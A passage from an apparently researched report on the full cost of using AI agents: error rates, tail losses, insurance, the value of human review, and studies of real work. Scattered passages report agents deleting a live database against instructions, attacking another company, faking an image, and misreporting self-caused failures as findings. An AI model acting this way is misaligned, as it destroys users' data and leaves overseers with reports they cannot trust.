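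The runs also have to resemble the real work. Running the same 91 tasks 330 times gives about 30,000 results, but a dangerous situation that isn't among those tasks will never come up. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of conditions for calculating a failure rate.

Other industries set much stricter targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the strictest level of an international standard for safety equipment requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. Engineers can't confirm the aviation target by testing alone, because that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Instead, they divide the system into parts, list the ways each can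 fail and estimate how the failures combine.

Something similar may be possible for agents, because broken rules are more common than disasters. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent skips an identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but a fraudster could exploit the same gap. If an agent skips the check in 2% of calls and one skipped check in 200 leads to a severe loss, then one call in 10,000 leads to a severe loss (own arithmetic). A few hundred runs are enough to roughly estimate the 2% rate, but the one-in-200 rate has to come from other evidence, such as fraud records.

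### Average losses and worst cases

The average cost of errors per task might not be enough to choose an agent, even if the rate and cost of every error were known. Suppose agent X makes a $500 mistake in one task out of ten, and agent Y makes a $500,000 mistake in one out of 10,000. Both lose $50 per task on average. A small firm that gives X 1,000 tasks a year will lose roughly $50,000. With Y, it has about a 90% chance of losing nothing and about a 10% chance of losing $500,000 or more, which could bankrupt it (own arithmetic). A company that runs many millions of tasks could treat the two agents much the same, as long as Y's errors are independent.

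One measure that separates them is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. In the worst 1% of tasks, X loses an average of $500 and Y an average of $5,000 (own arithmetic). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) combines this measure with the ordinary average to score the risk of an agent's session:

**Risk = (1 − κ) × average risk of the actions + κ × CVaR of the actions**

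The weight κ sets how much the worst actions count. If dollar losses per task replaced the paper's risk scores and κ were one half, X would come to $275 and Y to $2,525 (own arithmetic). But the formula can't make up for missing data. The paper tests it on simulated sessions and takes its loss sizes from past cyber, software and AI incidents, and it doesn't treat the sessions or the incidents as evidence of how often agents cause insurance claims.

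#### When everyone's agent fails at once

Companies can normally reduce such risks by pooling them. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, total losses will be close to $10 million a year and almost never exceed $14 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single defect affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that they lose $1 billion together and a 99% chance that they lose nothing (own arithmetic).

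The second case is extreme, but most agents do run on models from a few companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a fault in one company's software hit many businesses at once. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). No such event is on record, so the figure is based more on a scenario than on measured losses.

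### Losses that somebody else pays

The price of error is what the user would pay, so it leaves out harm to other people, however large, unless the user has to compensate them or cares about them anyway.

In one extreme example, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over claims that 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). In such a case, the hacked company pays for the cleanup, at least until a court decides otherwise, so the cost of the agents' runs doesn't include the damage.

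Contracts can also move losses onto the customer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other providers offer comparable terms. A business that pays $24,000 a year and loses $500,000 because of a model's error could then recover at most $24,000 (own arithmetic). The main exception is intellectual property, where several providers cover their customers against claims. Large businesses may absorb the remaining losses or pass them on, while small firms and consumers often have neither insurance nor a claim against the developer.

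### What documented incidents have cost

Few reports of agent failures include a dollar figure. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial company's accounting agent that came across a corrupted record. The tool for formatting the record failed, and instead of stopping, the agent kept trying to repair it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. The agent also disrupted live business transactions, and the $50,000 doesn't include that damage. Churchill's account is second-hand, from news coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant.

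Amazon's loss was larger and built up more slowly. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used Claude for coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months.

The best-documented error in an answer cost much less. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered it to pay damages. CSIS puts the loss at 812 Canadian dollars. That excludes the airline's legal costs, the bad publicity and any losses to customers who got the same wrong answer and didn't sue.

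These cases can't show what a typical error costs. The two largest are computing bills, which are easy to document because they are invoiced. When an agent deletes files or gives bad advice, the victims may never add up their losses. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, but they give no cost.

### Can insurers supply the price?

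Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular cost. If a policy for an agent costs $20,000 a year and the agent does 10,000 tasks a year, the user can add $2 to the cost of each task to account for the losses the policy covers (own arithmetic). A competitive premium would also be a better estimate of the risk than most users could make themselves.

So far, insurers mostly don't calculate such premiums. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that technology companies can add AI to a standard liability policy, with a premium based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Nobody examines how the model behaves, so a company with a careful agent may pay as much as one with a reckless agent. Insurers can't easily use test scores instead, because a model's rate of false statements changes with the test, the evaluator, the model version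 and the type of business.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI altogether. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Specialist policies exist, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. There is demand for cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

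CSIS says insurers can't price the risk because they don't know which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, a single defect could produce thousands of claims, and there is no typical loss. To illustrate the range of losses, it lists examples from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. But the Anthropic case was about copyright, and another listed loss, $25 million at the engineering firm Arup, came from a fraud in which criminals used a deepfake. The cost of AI errors probably does vary enormously, but this list is weak evidence of how much.

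Investigating a claim is difficult too. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by an actuary named Li, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what had happened because agents leave few records and may act differently when someone repeats the same task.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on collecting incident data, setting standards and modelling catastrophes. CSIS proposes a national incident database. Such a database would help estimate the size of losses, but calculating how often failures happen also requires a count of the tasks that went well, which only the companies running the agents have.

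Another approach is to limit what an agent can lose. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies insurance methods to single actions, such as issuing a refund or sending a legal email. The software around the agent starts with a reserve and cautiously prices the risk of each action relative to a safe default. If the remaining reserve covers that price, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software chooses a safer action or asks a person. With a reserve of $1,000, for example, it might allow a refund whose risk is priced at $5 but refer a payment whose risk is priced at $1,500 to a manager.

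This protects the user only if the prices are high enough, and they are hardest to set for actions whose consequences nobody foresees. Computing bills are much easier to limit, because the price of each call is known. A hard limit of $500 would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls (own arithmetic), even if the company didn't know how often agents get stuck on corrupted records.

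## How much checking is worth buying?

A review is a purchase. The user pays for some of a reviewer's time, and in return fewer errors take effect. Compared with using the result unchecked,

**Value of a review = chance of an error × chance of catching it × (price of error − repair cost)**

The repair cost comes off because somebody still has to fix every error the reviewer catches.

Suppose 5% of results are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, a missed error costs $1,000 and a repair costs $100. The review is worth 5% × 80% × $900 = $36, so it is a good buy at $20. If a better model gets only 1% of results wrong, the same review is worth $7.20 and the user should stop paying for it. Unchecked errors then cost an average of $10 per task, but preventing them would cost more. A higher price of error reverses the conclusion (all own arithmetic):

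| Chance of an error | Price of error | Value of a review | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $36.00 | Yes |
| 1% | $1,000 | $7.20 | No |
| 1% | $10,000 | $79.20 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $7.92 | No |

At an error rate of 1%, the review pays for itself once a missed error costs more than $2,600. Reviewers also reject good work. If this reviewer sends back 5% of the good results for an unnecessary $100 repair, the net saving per result falls from $7.20 to $2.25 (own arithmetic).

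The user can also buy a shorter review. Suppose the $20 pays for 12 minutes, and each minute catches the same share of the errors that remain. At an error rate of 2%, the full review is worth $14.40, less than its price. A three-minute review costs $5, catches a third of the errors and is worth about $6. At an error rate of 1%, even the first minute costs more than it saves (own arithmetic).

### When the worker decides how much to check

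This calculation treats the user as one person, but in most organisations an employee decides how carefully to check and the employer bears most of the loss. Huang and colleagues model that situation. A worker chooses what share of the work to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking it. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a more skilled checker catches more with the same effort. The worker redoes any failure that the check reveals, so for delegated work

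**Chance of success = chance the AI is right + chance the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × chance the worker gets it right**

The worker weighs the effort against the personal benefit of success and the personal loss from failure. Each additional task delegated changes the worker's net benefit by the same amount, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. The worker therefore does the tasks by hand, delegates them with checks, or delegates them without checks.

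In the paper's example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Here is what five workers would do with these values (own arithmetic):

| Checking skill (0 to 1) | Effort of working by hand | Worker's choice | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
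|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 | By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.36 | 1.0 | Delegate and check | 74% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | By hand | 75% | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | Delegate unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1, with an AI that is 70% accurate | 1.0 | Delegate unchecked | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The first two workers have almost the same checking skill, yet one delegates nothing and the other delegates everything, and the institution loses little from that switch. It loses more from the fourth worker, who gains 0.1 by delegating (working by hand would yield 3.0) while the institution loses about 2. The gap between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the institution would pay for checks that the worker skips. In the last row, a better AI leaves the institution worse off because it leads a fast worker who is poor at checking to stop working by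 hand.

The switch is abrupt because the payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of that share, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch becomes gradual. Harmful delegation is still possible, and becomes more common if workers overestimate the AI.

In the model, an employer who can see how much workers check can reduce harmful delegation by paying for checking directly. Paying more for successful results helps with some workers and backfires with others. Training is usually cheaper if it improves checking skill instead of working speed, assuming a unit of either costs the same.

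### How well do people check?

The chance of catching an error is the hardest number in the formula to find. Huang and colleagues estimate it for one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, in about a third less time. In the model, this means the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. But the estimate depends on the single case separating the AI's result from the assisted clinician's, and the paper offers it only as an illustration.

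In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows a record of its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

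The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished runs, two thirds of which had wrong answers. Participants spotted 39% of the errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the checklist, at nearly nine minutes per task. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

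The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface that linked each requirement to the evidence. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
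| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is this report's reconstruction from the published averages. It shows that participants caught no more errors with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original interface. With so few participants, it is uncertain whether the new interface helped them find errors faster, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is only slightly stronger.

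If a reviewer catches 54% of errors instead of 80%, the $36 review at the start of this section is worth about $24 (own arithmetic). The participants were checking an unfamiliar agent's answers to questions they hadn't written, so an expert checking familiar work may do better.

#### When errors are rare

At least half of the answers in the last two studies were wrong, so participants had good reason to look for mistakes. At work, a reviewer may read dozens of good results before a bad one. Experiments on visual search have found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Checking an agent's report is a different task, and the effect there may be larger or smaller. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the catch rate stayed at 80%, the value of a review would fall from $36 to $7.20. If the catch rate also fell to 50%, the value would fall to $4.50 (own arithmetic).

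When errors are rare, it is also hard to measure how well a reviewer catches them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A test with more defective and borderline items gives a steadier estimate, but the tester has to reweight the results to match the normal mix.

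#### When reviewers are scarce

Jarmak's book starts from the premise that reviewers for large codebases were already in short supply before agents started writing code. Small teams may be better off. To illustrate the shortage with my own numbers, suppose five reviewers each have two hours a day and spend half an hour on each change, so together they can review 20 changes a day. If agents raise the output to 40 changes a day, the reviewers have to halve the time they spend on each one or leave half of them unread.

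The reviewer's wage understates the cost of a review when the same time spent on another task would prevent losses larger than that wage. If 12 minutes on another task would prevent $60 of losses, a 12-minute review costs $60.

### Check everything, audit at random or select

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, and reviews have the same price and catch rate as in the first example. A warning signal flags 20% of the results, and these contain 60% of the errors. The table shows the savings after paying for the reviews (own arithmetic):

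| Policy | Cost of reviews | Net saving, 5% errors | Net saving, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $20,000 | $16,000 | −$12,800 |
| Audit a random 10% | $2,000 | $1,600 | −$1,280 |
| Check the flagged 20% | $4,000 | $17,600 | $320 |

Checking everything is the best policy when errors are expensive, because selective checking lets some through. At a 5% error rate, checking everything is better than checking only flagged outputs once a missed error costs more than $1,100 (own arithmetic). It requires enough reviewers who stay attentive.

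Random audits are a poor way to catch errors. If a randomly chosen review is worth its price, so is the next one, and the user should check everything. Audits are useful for estimating the error rate, which the user needs in order to choose a checking policy. For a good estimate, the audits have to be thorough and the sample truly random and fairly large. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 45% chance of finding none in 100 audits (own arithmetic). Audits may also encourage employees to check their own work, if they know it might be audited.

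The saving from selective review depends on how well the warning signal predicts errors. If the flags were no better than chance, the saving at a 5% error rate would fall from $17,600 to $3,200 (own arithmetic). An agent's readiness to submit its work is a weak signal. Among 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them. Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence isn't reliably better at separating successes from failures in newer models.

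Whether a result is worth checking also depends on how much an error would cost, not just on how uncertain the agent is. In the first table, a 1% chance of a $10,000 error justifies more review than a 5% chance of a $1,000 one. A payment system can therefore have a person review large payments even when the agent is confident. Whatever the rule, the user should audit some of the unflagged results, because otherwise nobody will find out which errors the signal misses.

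The same choice arises with automatic checkers inside an agent's run. In tests of coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step multiplied the total cost by 2.1 to 3.9. Checks can also save money by preventing wasted steps. With checks on 15% of steps, runs would have to become 22% shorter to break even if the agent's own model did the checking, or 10% shorter if a small local model did, ignoring the cost of running it. The largest observed reductions in run length were 17% and 19%, so only the local model could break even at that rate of checking.

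### Is checking becoming the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking is becoming the scarce input in the economy. More computing keeps making AI work cheaper, but checking it still takes experienced people's time. They write the cost as

**Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience**

The time it takes to discover an error can range from milliseconds, when a compiler catches it, to years, when the error is a bad investment. Experts get faster with experience, but their pay may rise more than their speed. If an expert with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much (own arithmetic). Automation may remove the junior jobs in which people learn to check.

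The cost of checking can matter more than the cost of AI. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovering knowledge with AI, divides the budget by the cost of generating and verifying one candidate. By this method, $1,000 buys 45 reviewed results if each attempt costs $2 and each review costs $20. Halving the cost of an attempt raises that to 47, while halving the cost of a review raises it to 83 (own arithmetic). In the GDPval calculations, review took up a larger share of the cost as the models' drafts improved.

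Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check only a sample of the work, and to pay for experts mainly where the firms are liable for failures. Elsewhere they expect firms to check too little, because each firm pays for all of its checking while other people bear some of the losses and share some of the benefits.

Parts of this argument follow from how the model is set up. The formula includes the expert's wage for the whole wait, because the expert remains responsible, so long-term decisions will almost certainly look too expensive to check. Strategy and investment decisions made by humans involve the same wait. The model also reclassifies any check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, as execution. Checks that become cheap then no longer count as verification, which makes it hard to show from evidence that verification is no longer scarce.

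*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing to work that only looks like an achievement. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive, but if all firms do so, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the effect. In this model, more verification alone doesn't necessarily raise social welfare, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. The paper is theoretical, and Pinter took the main parameter values from language models' estimates.

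#### Making checks cheaper

The main reply is that AI also lowers the cost of checking. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. The AI writes a formal proof, and a small program rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

There is now good evidence that AI can write such proofs for large projects. Experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Nobody has to read all of them, because software checks the proof. A mathematician only has to confirm that the statement at the end is Fermat's theorem.

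Software has benefited too. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took 20 person-years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

When checks are cheaper, more of them are worth buying. If a review in the first example cost $2 rather than $20, it would pay for itself at error rates as low as 0.28%, instead of 2.8% (own arithmetic). Total spending on checks could therefore rise even as each one gets cheaper.

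People can also make work easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader has to reconstruct it. If an author spends half an hour to save each of 20 readers ten minutes, the net saving is almost three hours (own arithmetic).

A formal proof covers only what somebody has stated precisely. A program proven free of memory errors can still calculate the wrong tax. Nobody could specify in Lean what would make the golf club's reservation guide in GDPval good. AI can still help a reviewer with such work by linking claims to their sources, but the links in Magentic-UI's new interface did not change the number of errors caught.

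## Do full costs change the verdict on readiness for real work?

A system is ready for a task if it matches the quality of the best alternative at a lower full cost, counting inference, review, repair, missed errors and waiting. The best alternative may be a person, a cheaper model, ordinary software, or a person who uses AI for part of the work. The alternative is leaving the task undone if nobody would otherwise do it.

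An agent's work is seldom equal in quality to a person's, so the comparison should include the cost of the difference. Suppose an agent saves $200 a task before counting missed errors, but its rate of missed errors is one percentage point higher than a person's, and each missed error costs $5,000. The extra errors cost an average of $50 a task, which reduces the saving to $150 (own arithmetic). If the agent's error rate is lower than the person's, the difference adds to the saving.

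GDPval's savings came from a formula that combined separate measurements. Other studies come closer to observing the work itself.

### Programmers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

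Completion time is a good measure of full cost because it includes time spent writing prompts, checking the output and fixing it. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. At that rate, work that costs $1,500 without AI would cost $1,785 with it even if tokens were free (own arithmetic), so the tools were not worth using on these tasks.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. On ten hours of work, they would have thought they had saved two hours when they had lost nearly two (own arithmetic). Surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them, or how long they spend fixing its output, rely on the same kind of self-assessment. Many also lack a comparison group, so they don't show whether fixing AI output takes longer than fixing a colleague's draft.

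In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI this time, and the 47 new developers were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

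These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of the saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4%, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. The measured saving is 49% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but only 4% if they leave out the longest (own arithmetic). METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Some developers also worked on something else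 while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

The inference cost starts to matter when the speedup is small. If a two-hour task costs $240 in labour, a 6% saving is worth $14.40. An agent that costs $5 uses up about a third of that saving, and one that costs $20 loses money (own arithmetic).

### Code that passes the tests

Benchmarks usually grade code with automatic tests, but in an open-source project a maintainer decides whether to merge a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

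Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, the share of problems with a mergeable patch was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

A mergeable patch costs about twice what the test results suggest, because only about half of the patches that pass are mergeable. The inference cost is so low that doubling it hardly matters, but maintainers also have to review the patches they reject. If a patch costs 70 cents to generate and takes 15 minutes to review at $120 an hour, and half of the patches are merged, each merged patch costs about $61, of which $60 is review (own arithmetic).

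The gap also affects the choice of model. On the 95 problems, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the tests. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. For a project that pays people to tidy up code, this difference should matter more than a few cents in inference costs.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write mergeable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. Some of the rejected patches worked but didn't follow the project's style, which may be quick to fix. OpenAI also points out that tests written for one particular change can wrongly fail other valid solutions, though METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. The models are old now, and METR has only weak evidence about whether the gap was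 growing or shrinking.

### A research group's own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly and marks the results by the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

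*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The 17-point gap could easily be worth more than any difference in inference cost. Suppose a task takes $1,000 of staff time and the repair cost is proportional to the share of requirements the model misses. Repairing Fable's work would then cost $180 and Astra's $350, so Fable would be the better choice even if its run cost $100 more (own arithmetic).

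However, repair costs are probably not proportional. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to catch this and rerun the experiment to avoid publishing a false result.

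Repairing a draft can take more work than starting again. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to rewrite it from scratch. If each comment took two minutes, the feedback wasted about 80 minutes (own arithmetic). This is a single case with a model from 2025, but the researcher compared the draft with the work it was supposed to replace, which most rework surveys don't do.

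The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

Which of the two leading models scores higher also depends on the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. OpenAI's models also made up nearly all of the cost-accuracy frontier. The three-point gap could be due to chance (own arithmetic), and Epoch's test has far fewer tasks, so neither result shows which model is better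 in general.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete projects that clients paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, animations and floor plans. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work. The Decoder gives their combined price as $144,000, an average of $600 per project (own arithmetic). Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

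When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent reached only 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) reports 16.1%, a difference of less than one project, and dates the result to July 2026. Fable 5 is now two versions old, so current models may well do better.

The researchers capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. With these caps, the full-cost formula gives an unusually clear answer. If a freelancer does every project that the agent fails, an attempt saves money only if the attempt and its review cost less than the automation rate times the freelancer's price. The last two columns are own arithmetic:

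| Model | Automation rate | Spending cap | Most that attempt and review can cost on a $600 project | Project price at which a full-cap attempt breaks even, before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | $950 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | $800 |

An agent that spends its whole budget therefore saves nothing on the average project, even before the cost of review. Actual spending was lower, since the researchers set the caps high enough that most projects would finish within them. But review adds to the cost, because the reviewer has to open and inspect the files in professional software.

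Costs can also reverse the ranking. If both models spend their full budgets, Fable 5 costs $100 more than Opus 4.8 and its success rate is 7.5 percentage points higher. Opus 4.8 is therefore the better buy on projects for which the freelancer would charge less than about $1,330 (own arithmetic).

Trying an agent on expensive projects makes more sense than the low automation rate suggests. Success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. If Fable 5 also succeeds 15.8% of the time on $3,000 projects, each attempt saves an average of $474 in freelancer fees. Subtracting the full $150 for inference leaves $324 for review (own arithmetic).

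Letting another model do the review would be risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and assessed them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were bad (own arithmetic). In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. The judge ranked the models in almost the right order, so it is more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether to accept its work.

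Even a much higher automation rate wouldn't show that agents can replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects, like GDPval's tasks, are well defined and largely self-contained.

### Where full costs favour AI

#### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already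 shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer (2026).

This trial fits the readiness criterion well because it compared two complete ways of screening, including the radiologists' work and their mistakes. Screening with AI did better on quality and used less labour. If the reduction in workload means 44% fewer readings, it saves 0.88 of the usual two readings per woman. At an assumed $10 per reading, the software would save money at any price below $8.80 per woman, even without counting the value of finding more cancers (own arithmetic).

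Besides clinical results like these, a cost-effectiveness analysis would have to include the software's actual price, the follow-up tests and treatment, and any gain in the length and quality of women's lives. Earlier detection is valuable mainly if it leads to better outcomes, and some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm.

Checking whether a single scan was read correctly can take years, because a missed cancer may only show up later. The trial measured the error rate once, and screening programmes can use the result for many similar scans. They have to keep monitoring the error rate when the software, scanners or patients change. Reusing a measured error rate is harder for office agents, whose tasks differ more from one another.

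#### Machine-checked proofs

In the proof project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026, checking costs almost nothing, even though a missed security flaw could be very expensive. For some of the 123 software libraries, Claude had to fix bugs before the property it was proving was true.

The labour saving is hard to calculate, because in most cases nobody would have paid a person to write the proof. The realistic alternative is a library without a proof, so the benefit is the harm that the proof prevents. It would be wrong to credit Claude, for each library, with saving as much labour as people spent verifying seL4. That work took 20 person-years, which would cost about $4.8 million at 2,000 hours a year and $120 an hour (own arithmetic).

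That benefit depends on what the proof covers. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A company whose programs use several threads or larger inputs still needs other checks.

#### Research at OpenAI

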